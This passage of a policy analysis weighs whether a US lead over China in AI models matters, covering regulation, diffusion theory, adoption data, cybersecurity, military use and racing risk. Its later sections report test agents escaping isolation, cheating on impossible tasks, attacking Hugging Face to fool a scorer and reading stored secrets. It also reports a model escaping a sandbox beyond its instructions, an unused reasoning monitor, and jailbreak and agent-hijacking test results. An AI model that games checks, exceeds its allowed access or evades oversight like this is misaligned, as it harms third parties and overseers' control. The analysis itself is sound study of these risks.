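Uncertainty about a law can delay investment even before anyone enforces it. When GDPR took effect, companies didn't know which grounds for using personal data the courts would accept. Jia and colleagues point out that small firms often rely on the compliance systems of large platforms, many of which announced their plans only around the day the law took effect. An investor facing that uncertainty may sensibly wait. The European Commission has tried to avoid a repeat with guidelines on who counts as a provider of a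 general-purpose model, which its *General FAQ* presents as a source of legal certainty.

Supporters of overriding state laws argue that one national rule would remove this duplication and uncertainty. They also object to state laws on democratic grounds. A developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so a rule made in California affects Texans, who cannot vote there.

Overriding state laws, however, would probably do little to extend the US lead over China. The California and New York laws have much in common, so a frontier developer that complies with one already meets many of the other's requirements. State rules differ more for companies that use AI in areas such as hiring, and a single standard could help those companies adopt AI faster. Without a federal law to replace the state ones, overriding them would remove the main binding American rules on frontier models and save the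 largest developers very little.

The Justice Department's court challenges to state laws are meant to end uncertainty, but they add to it for a time because companies have to prepare for either side to win. A federal statute could settle whether state laws apply, though Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would do so only in part, because states could keep stricter requirements.

Small developers have a better case for relief because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A €400,000 compliance bill is 20% of a €2 million project but 0.4% of a €100 million one. Abiri reports that after the Dodd-Frank Act, 90% of small American banks had higher compliance costs by their own account, and many stopped offering mortgages. Excessive AI regulation would similarly protect today's largest companies from new competitors, according to the Hoover Institution paper.

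Lawmakers have tried to avoid this with thresholds. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros, and says that only a handful of companies make models with systemic risk. Smaller providers must still meet the basic duties.

A compute threshold can also exempt a strong competitor. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls below the EU's default threshold, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, even though it scored nearly as high as GPT-5. A rule based on compute alone may therefore burden the leader more than an efficient follower.

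### How rules could protect a lead

Some supporters of regulation argue that it helps the leader by preventing accidents. Egan and colleagues warn that an AI disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned it against nuclear power. *Regulate or Compete*, a 2023 essay in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, adds the example of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, after which an inquiry found that the operator had failed to meet basic safety requirements. Accidents can also delay AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after security incidents.

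The benefit of lighter regulation depends on how likely a serious setback is. Suppose a disaster would stop American development for two years, and safety rules delay developers by one month a year. The rules would save as much time as they take, on average, if they reduced the yearly chance of such a disaster by about four percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm the disaster would do to people.

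The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and costs were rising. Advocates of light regulation can also reply that strict rules after the accident did much of the damage to the nuclear industry. But that partly supports Egan and colleagues, who fear that a disaster would lead to this kind of harsh, hurried regulation.

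Clear liability rules can help an industry. In the early 1970s, American credit-card companies made customers pay for fraud on stolen cards. Congress limited customers' liability in 1974, so the payment networks had to bear more of the losses. Navigating AI Risks cites an account that this change increased trust in cards and led the payment networks to detect suspicious purchases with neural networks, one of the technology's first commercial uses. A similar rule for AI would make developers or their business customers pay for certain harms. This would give them a reason to prevent those harms and might make buyers more confident.

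It is harder to show that regulation creates trust in AI. The same newsletter reported that 78% of Chinese people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. China had more AI rules, but Chinese people could be more optimistic for many other reasons, including decades of fast economic growth.

Some of the evidence that rules speed up innovation is also weaker than it looks. Abiri reports that IBM cut the time it took to clear outside data for use by 58% after adopting common standards on where data comes from, but these were industry standards rather than a law. He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth in digital assets, not AI. He also reports that financial start-ups that completed testing under the British regulator's supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their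 peers. The regulator chose which firms to admit, so many of them may have been more promising from the start. Another study he cites put the increase in funding at 15%.

Egan and colleagues favor fairly light oversight. They recommend more money for CAISI, legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and rehearsals for major incidents. They want the government to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing but introduce them only if voluntary cooperation proves inadequate. The government would do most of this work rather than developers, so these measures would shorten the lead only slightly even if they never prevented a disaster.

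## Whether a lead in models becomes economic and military power

The country with the best models gains little from them if its firms and armed forces don't use them. Many people who study the competition therefore care more about adoption than about which country's models are half a year ahead. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former adviser to President Obama, says that American laboratories are chasing the prize while the Chinese government and its laboratories chase the application. If he is right, the United States could stay ahead on Epoch's index while China benefits more from AI.

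### Ding's theory of general-purpose technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed the theory behind this view in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review for the International Monetary Fund, Ding argues that nations rise when they adopt general-purpose technologies across many sectors, which he calls diffusion, and not when they dominate a few leading industries.

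A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings large gains only once people change other things to suit it. Ding's standard example is electricity. Early factories drove all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. To gain much from electricity, owners had to power each machine separately and rearrange the factory floor. They also needed power stations and a supply network. Such changes have often taken four or five decades.

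His argument has four steps:

1. No country can keep a foundational technology to itself, so rivals soon have access to much the same inventions.
2. The country that gains most is the one where the most firms put the technology to use.
3. That depends less on famous inventors than on a large supply of ordinary engineers, and on universities that work closely with industry.
4. Decades of faster productivity growth produce a bigger and richer economy, which a government can turn into military strength.

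In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argues that Britain overtook France and the Netherlands in the Industrial Revolution because machinists across the economy could build and run iron machinery, which he thinks mattered more than the cotton boom. Between about 1870 and 1914, he says, Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by making sewing machines, bicycles and much else from interchangeable parts. Its land-grant universities trained mechanical engineers all over the country. A *New Yorker* review quoted by Princeton University Press adds that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles.

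Japan's experience is a warning that a lead in technology may not become lasting economic power. In the 1980s Japan took much of the market for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Its productivity reached about 90% of the American level and then stalled. Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with their American counterparts, while those that used it fell far behind because Japan had trained too few software engineers.

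These cases are good evidence that a country can lead an industry without leading the world economy, but weaker evidence that being first hardly matters. Ding himself says that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stagnation, and the United States invented much of modern computing as well as adopting it quickly.

Many people who cite Ding conclude that China is winning, but he thinks nearly the opposite. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) relies on his book and argues that China may be years ahead in deployment. Ding (2023) told the Senate in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China is far from being a science and technology superpower if judged by its capacity to adopt technology. Chinese businesses often need cloud computing to run AI, but they use it at half the American rate. Ding also expects central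 direction to work worse for AI than it did for high-speed rail, because small and medium-sized firms have to find their own uses for AI.

Hao Chen, a Harvard researcher, has more confidence in the Chinese state. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he describes a system in which Beijing sets goals, local governments pursue them, state investors fund the firms that build applications, and large manufacturers agree to be the first customers. He agrees with Ding that a good model does not produce any of this automatically, but they disagree about whether officials can. The best test would be how many small Chinese firms are using AI in a few years.

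### Whether AI will follow the pattern

Unlike electricity, an AI system that can do an engineer's work might help to redesign a factory, write the software that connects the system to the firm's records, and train the staff. Adoption could then take far less time than it did for electricity or computers. A government could also gain a great deal before the whole economy adopts AI, if it put AI researchers to work in the way Aschenbrenner expects.

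Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a lead in models will widen into a lead in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and ranks model intelligence as the most important part of the competition, ahead of adoption at home and sales abroad. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

Ding replied two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. The more than ten general-purpose technologies covered in his book all took a long time to spread through economies. He accepts that AI might differ, especially if it speeds up its own development, but points to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to change their own jobs to supervising it. Ding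 asks how long a whole economy or army would need to make the same adjustment.

The example supports both sides. The engineers had to reorganise, but losing one day in five is a modest loss when AI writes all the code, and they adjusted in far less than a decade. However, they worked at the company that made the model, and a bank with forty-year-old software and a regulator to satisfy will take longer. A ChinAI reader who admired the book fairly complained that Ding's reply barely considers rapid self-improvement. His history is a good guide if AI remains a tool that people must learn to use, but not if AI can replace those people.

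Even with slow adoption, a lead in models is worth something. The benefit can be put in months:

*lead in use = lead in models − extra time the leader's users take to adopt*.

Suppose American models arrive six months before Chinese ones, but American firms take two years to put a new capability to work and Chinese firms take one. Chinese firms then benefit six months sooner, despite having worse models. Adoption times can easily differ between countries by more than six months, and when they do, that difference matters more than the gap between the models.

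### China's AI Plus targets

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) sets the targets of the AI Plus plan. The penetration rate of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent" economy and society.

The State Council does not say what the percentages are shares of. Its list of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars, household appliances and wearables, so China could make a lot of progress towards 70% by selling new phones. A family replacing an old phone would help to meet the target, as would a factory reorganising production around AI.

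The practical measures are easier to judge. The plan calls for test centres for applications, shared datasets, cheaper computing power, government purchasing and more tolerance of failed experiments. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports more than 30 national test centres, including one for industrial software in Shandong. Under a separate manufacturing plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, 1,000 selected companies will serve as models for others. These measures address the weakness Ding identified, because a small manufacturer can copy a tested system more cheaply than it can develop its own.

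### Why the surveys disagree

CSIS compares three surveys. China is ahead of the United States in the one by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes Research, level in the one by the consultancy McKinsey, and behind in the one by Microsoft.

| Survey | Date | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey | March 2025 | Survey respondents using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
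| Microsoft | November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The SAS survey counted an organisation as a user whether it had a small trial in one office or AI in every department. It found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI, so China's 18-point lead in the survey seems to come from wider but shallower use. Microsoft counted people, including the many Chinese who work on farms or in small shops that a business survey would miss. Its percentages still imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. The number of users matters to a company that wants customers or data, but the percentage is a better guide to how far AI has changed the economy.

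Respondents to McKinsey's survey were probably about equally likely to use AI at work in Greater China and North America. In Greater China, 25% used it regularly for work and 31% for both work and personal purposes, against 15% and 42% in North America. In each region the two figures add up to the total in the table, so the first group probably used AI only for work.

The three surveys span sixteen months, during which AI use grew quickly everywhere. None is recent enough to show what has happened since AI agents became common in 2026.

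Newer Chinese figures vary just as widely. China's planning agency told reporters that AI had reached over 80% of key industries, according to Xinhua's December report. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) gives the industry ministry's figure for larger manufacturers as just over 30%. For the first half of 2026, Exame's *Um terço das áreas prioritárias da indústria chinesa já adota inteligência artificial* (2026) puts AI adoption at 34.2% across priority uses in manufacturing, but reports that only 10.6% of large manufacturers used large AI models to innovate and change their business.

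An industry can count as having AI even if only some of its factories do, and a camera that spots scratched parts can count as AI even if it doesn't use a large model. Of these figures, the 10.6% is the most relevant to the frontier, because the United States leads in large models. It also suggests that most of China's big manufacturers don't yet use large models much.

Klaassen and McDonald say that 40% of American and European firms have integrated AI into their work, but this figure is not comparable with either the 80% or the 10.6% reported for China. The evidence does not show that China has a general lead in adoption. If anything, Microsoft's figures and the gap in cloud computing favour the United States.

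Klaassen and McDonald also argue that distrust will hold Western countries back. They cite a 2025 poll in which 72% of Chinese people said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. They want independent safety tests and worker protections to close the gap. If they are right, removing safety rules could slow American adoption. But in Microsoft's survey, Americans used AI far more than Chinese people did. Distrust may matter more for AI in hospitals or schools than for chatbots, which people choose to use.

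### Robots and factories

China's clearest advantage is in factories. According to CSIS, it had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald put the number of factory workers at about 105 million in China and 13 million in the United States. These figures give 19 robots per 1,000 workers in China and 30 in the United States. Yet Klaassen and McDonald also report that China has passed Germany and Japan in robots per worker. That ranking must use a much narrower count of Chinese workers, so the comparison depends heavily on who counts as a factory worker.

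Many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and involve little AI. They still give China an advantage if better AI can control them, because China already has the machines, suppliers and technicians. Chen is cautious about humanoid robots, which could do a wider range of jobs. Several Chinese makers have produced more than 1,000, but robot hands remain clumsy, and models trained on text are bad at judging distance and movement. He thinks these problems might take five to ten years to solve.

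AI can already save money on simpler jobs. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) describes a factory in Nanjing owned by ZTE, which makes telecommunications equipment. More than 80 AI agents there decide which materials to move and when, and overnight they bring the next day's supplies closer to the production lines. ZTE says this cut the distance travelled to collect materials from over 400 kilometres a month to about 160. The company chose the example and reported the result itself, but work like this doesn't need the best model in the world, so a factory loses little by using one that is six months old.

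### Chinese models in foreign businesses

American companies can adopt Chinese models too. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the American search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Edelman says companies tell him privately that they dislike running Chinese open-weight models but do so because the models cost 5% as much as American equivalents. He doesn't name the companies, and the saving will vary with the task.

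Anthropic, which loses sales when businesses choose Chinese open-weight models, says that businesses still use these models less than closed frontier models. That can be true even if many businesses use Chinese models, because a company may pay for Claude to write difficult software and use Qwen to answer routine questions. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one download can serve millions of customers or none.

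China also gains less from foreign use of its open-weight models than the United States gains from foreign use of Claude. If Airbnb runs Qwen on an American company's servers, Alibaba may receive nothing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, so they can profit from Chinese models as well as American ones. China does gain influence over which tools developers learn, and perhaps customers for later products. Chen expects these gains to be larger if DeepSeek and Huawei sell models and chips together to poorer countries, where price matters most. Cheap Chinese models also help American firms adopt AI, so it is harder to credit American adoption to America's lead in models.

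### What the frontier earns

Customers pay for the best models. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) reports nearly $70 billion for OpenAI two months later. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and annualised revenue projects a short recent period over a whole year, so neither company had earned that much in twelve months. The OpenAI figure is less certain because The Business Times had put the company's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion in mid-August. Either annualised revenue rose by as much as 75% in under seven weeks or the two reports counted different things.

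Even if these revenue estimates are far off, the two American companies earn many times what their Chinese rivals do. Buyers are spending tens of billions of dollars on newer models when they could use a cheap one from a few months ago, so a short lead evidently has commercial value.

The companies' profits depend not only on revenue but also on the enormous sums they both spend on computing power. Their revenue is also a small part of national power. The two figures total about $135 billion, less than half a percent of America's yearly output. The effect on the wider economy depends on how much customers gain from what they buy.

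So far that gain has been hard to find. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report which found that 95% of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss. CSIS calculates that without spending on information-processing equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. Much of AI's contribution to growth at that point came from building data centres, not from using them. (The calculation probably exaggerates this, since the United States imported much of the equipment, and imports do not add to GDP.)

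Both findings predate the agents of 2026, so they can't show that current systems are failing to raise productivity. Ding would also expect a delay, because firms gained little from electricity before they rearranged their factories. But this explanation fits disappointing results and good ones equally well. If AI is following the pattern, gains should appear first among firms that reorganised early, and later in national statistics.

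### What a few months buy in cybersecurity

A short lead is much more clearly useful in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find security flaws in software without human help. When the company announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems before anyone else had a comparable tool.

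Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates that the leading Chinese open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Defenders therefore have roughly that long before anyone can download a similarly capable model. In that time they must find the flaws, write and test fixes, and get users to install them. Installation can take longest, because many organisations update their systems slowly and some old equipment can't be updated at all.

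To illustrate how much each month matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that developers need two months to find and repair a set of flaws, and that the number of unrepaired machines then halves every month. A quarter of the machines are still exposed after four months, but only about 3% after seven. Eight times as many machines would therefore be at risk at the low end of UK AISI's estimate as at the high end.

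At least one defender, Mozilla, used the time well. Anthropic reports that with Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in April than in all of 2025, almost 20 times its monthly average for that year. But Firefox is a favourable case, because Mozilla controls the code, employs security specialists and can send updates straight to users. A hospital that depends on software from a defunct supplier has none of these advantages. The number of bugs fixed also doesn't measure how dangerous they were, so the reduction in risk may be much smaller than twentyfold.

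The window for Mythos was longer than UK AISI's range suggests. In December, eight months after the announcement, 80,000 Hours was still waiting for a Chinese equivalent. Defenders with access could therefore have finished a lot of work, but the extra time did not help organisations outside the programme unless their suppliers were in it.

Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had early access and could have used it against American infrastructure. Ding partly agrees, because Chinese rules might require a lab to report software flaws to the state. But he notes that the rules are vague about who must report, and that the ministry may struggle to handle the reports. He also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. He interprets Mozilla's experience as showing that many of its systems were already fairly secure.

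This is the best example of a lead that is valuable but temporary. American developers can give defenders a new head start with each model, even if China always catches up half a year later. The benefit depends on keeping the model from attackers and on defenders making the repairs, and light regulation doesn't guarantee that either will happen.

### From models to military power

Anthropic expects armed forces to use new capabilities almost at once. It writes that a government could put a new model's skill at targeting or coordinating drones into the field "in weeks, not years". It cites the war in Ukraine, where some equipment can now be developed and tested in weeks. Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones, and that many problems remain before armies can use AI drones on a large scale.

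His research on electricity suggests a slower process. Electrification changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. AI could well do the same, since planning repairs or moving supplies resembles the work of ZTE's warehouse agents. Such uses could make an army much stronger without attracting much attention, and the side that reorganised best would gain the most.

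The formula for firms also applies to armies, with procurement as the delay. If the Pentagon took a year to approve a model and the Chinese armed forces took three months, China would field an equivalent capability three months sooner, even with models six months behind. Anthropic fears that China would do this, but Ding disputes the common belief that China combines civilian and military technology better than the United States. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between the civilian and military sectors. He adds that the American armed forces probably lead the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing.

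The best-documented Chinese case is stronger evidence of purchases than of military results. According to Anthropic, the People's Liberation Army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support offensive cyber operations. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, so it has a reason to stress the threat. Purchases also don't show that the systems work in combat or that soldiers trust them.

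DeepSeek's models were not even China's best by Epoch's scores, but the army may have preferred them because it can run open-weight models on its own machines without connecting to a supplier. Reliability, secrecy and a good supply of drones can matter more to a commander than a slightly higher model score. Little public evidence links a model's rank to success in battle. Armed forces could gather some by giving the same unit an older and a newer model in repeated exercises, but they would have good reason to keep the results secret.

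## Whether racing has raised the risk of large-scale harm

A lead is worth having only if its benefits outweigh the danger that the race adds. Racing could add to systemic risk by leading developers to test less and weaken their safeguards, by giving many more people access to dangerous capabilities, or by making whole economies depend on one enormous investment. There are signs of all three, but it is harder to tell whether competition caused them and, if so, whether the competitors who mattered were Chinese or American.

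### Promises that depend on competitors

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company later said the promise had applied regardless of what other developers did.

Anthropic replaced the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of its competitors from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety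 research. Anthropic loosened its earlier promise in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

An appendix keeps two promises to delay. Both concern models that cross the company's threshold of two years' progress in one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
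- If every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the case that most worries critics of racing. The first promise may lapse just when Anthropic reaches the threshold, because OpenAI is too strong for Anthropic to be sure it is the only company there. METR's November estimate suggests that the threshold is near. Chinese developers are about half a year behind, so the competitor that releases Anthropic from this promise is most likely to be American.

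Competition was only one reason for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed ambiguous tests and an "anti-regulatory political climate". Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that the risk is high either. Long laboratory trials take so much time that more powerful models are out before they end. Some security measures may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that stopping the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

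The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure. In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that this explanation left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". Anthropic kept the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it added risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The evidence therefore shows that Anthropic weakened its promise about future models, but it doesn't show that it weakened protection on current ones.

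OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

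The last condition prevents a race to the bottom but lets the least careful developer set the minimum level of safety. If OpenAI were at 0.8 on the two-team model's scale, where 1 is complete safety, and a competitor released a dangerous model at 0.5, OpenAI could drop to just above 0.5. It would still have to show that this added little risk, but that is easier to argue once a less safe model is already on the market.

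OpenAI has also reportedly shortened its tests. According to TechBriefly (2025), unnamed testers said they had six months to examine GPT-4 but under a week for o3. They had discovered some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. The article attributes the rush to competition, including from DeepSeek, and is unusual in naming a Chinese company. This evidence is thin because the testers are anonymous and better tools may have made testing faster. But returning to six months of testing before each release would use up nearly all of the public lead over China, so some precautions do conflict with speed.

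### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, without internet access and mostly without permission to communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to reach each other and the internet anyway. Without being told to, they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

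OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve legitimately, and within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the cheating would pass. OpenAI later explained that its scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to fool.

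The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. The damage was therefore small by the standard of "systemic risk", but the loss of control was serious. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a similar attack could hit a bank or a hospital.

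OpenAI had several chances to prevent it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused |
| 8 July | With the affected service rebuilt, testing is under way again, and agents set up a new message board |
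| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

The company discovered its part in the breach nine days after the breach began. The staff who dealt with the July outage did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* describes an earlier case in which a researcher challenged a version of Claude Mythos Preview to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then, without being asked, took further steps to reach the wider internet.

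The public record probably misses some incidents. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. METR had foreseen this danger. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

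### Whether haste caused the breach

In its public account, OpenAI attributed the breach to training that had sometimes rewarded cheating, impossible tasks with no safe way to give up, agents that adopted goals from one another, and missing safeguards. It did not cite haste or competition as a cause. The breach happened while OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were so that it could choose safeguards for them, so the problem was how it ran the tests rather than a lack of testing.

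The missing safeguards are the best clue to whether racing raised the risk. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and warns staff about dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, giving a model the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

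This partly answers a question that Abiri left open, about which precautions a country can require without falling behind. Monitoring a test uses some computing power but need not delay a release by months. Stronger isolation is more disruptive. When OpenAI first disclosed the breach, it said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and by August it was reporting significant delays to its research. A company in a hurry therefore had a reason to put off precautions that would slow its research, but much less reason to skip monitoring.

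The outside investigators couldn't say which explanation was right. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the company's handling of the incident from their investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text.

The most direct evidence of haste comes from *New York Times* reporting, reproduced by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. According to the newspaper, two OpenAI employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no new security measures followed. The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous. Four people familiar with OpenAI's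 training also told Reuters that the company often runs many tests at once and staff sometimes struggle to keep up, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

A release deadline doesn't fully explain the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led it. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the outside investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model involved that reached the public. A deadline for Sol could still have contributed, because the two models shared a test environment. If executives left that environment poorly monitored to release Sol on time, every other model in it was poorly monitored too.

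Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the breach, and that stories of rogue machines help it avoid responsibility. Another expert told Scientific American that letting an agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* instead describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and stresses how capable the models had become.

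Greater model capability made the breach possible, but it can't be the whole cause if the same model attacks infrastructure a hundred times less often under ordinary safeguards. There is good evidence that OpenAI was careless and some evidence that this was because it was in a hurry. OpenAI did not mention China in its explanation, and neither did the executives in their reported reply.

Learning more from inside OpenAI may become harder. By October, the company was in a public dispute over its firing of safety staff who had been involved in the investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three of them published a letter.

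### Dangerous capabilities in more hands

Competition also affects who can use a dangerous model. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for its user. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

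The test did not measure whether the answers would help a criminal. A weak model that agrees to everything can do less harm than a strong one that occasionally agrees to a harmful request. The test also covered only one company's models from 2025, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The 2026 official evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 mainly measured capability. The two models' lag is somewhat reassuring for now, because a model that is poor at cyberattacks is less dangerous even if it refuses nothing.

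The reassurance won't last if Chinese models keep improving without better safeguards. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a common view that open-weight models were three to six months behind the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. By that estimate, comparable open-weight models would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027, and anyone could download them. Users can sometimes remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model once people have copied it.

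Racing can bring that date forward even if the gap between the two countries never changes. Suppose open-weight models always trail the American frontier by six months. If competition leads American developers to reach a dangerous capability a year sooner, everyone else also gets it a year sooner. Defenders still have six months between the capability's first appearance and its open-weight release, but hospitals and power companies have one year less to replace old equipment before the dangerous period starts.

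Competition is one reason companies publish their models. A developer with less money and fewer chips can win users quickly by giving its model away. American companies also have commercial reasons to support open models. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic did not sign.

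Wide access can also help victims of attacks. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it asked proprietary AI models to help with the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese model instead. Safeguards that block criminals can also block victims, and CAISI's test of malicious requests doesn't measure this. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its own models for defence, but smaller victims may not get such an offer.

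### One large bet

By the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, companies worldwide are spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, which is a little under 1% of world output. They can recover the money only if customers spend far more on AI than they do now. OpenAI needs $200 billion a year in revenue by 2030 to make a profit, according to Built In. If its annualised revenue was near $70 billion in September 2026, it has to grow by about 30% a year for four years. If the lower August figure of $40 billion is more accurate, it has to grow by about 50% a year. Young technology companies have grown faster, but rarely from such a large base.

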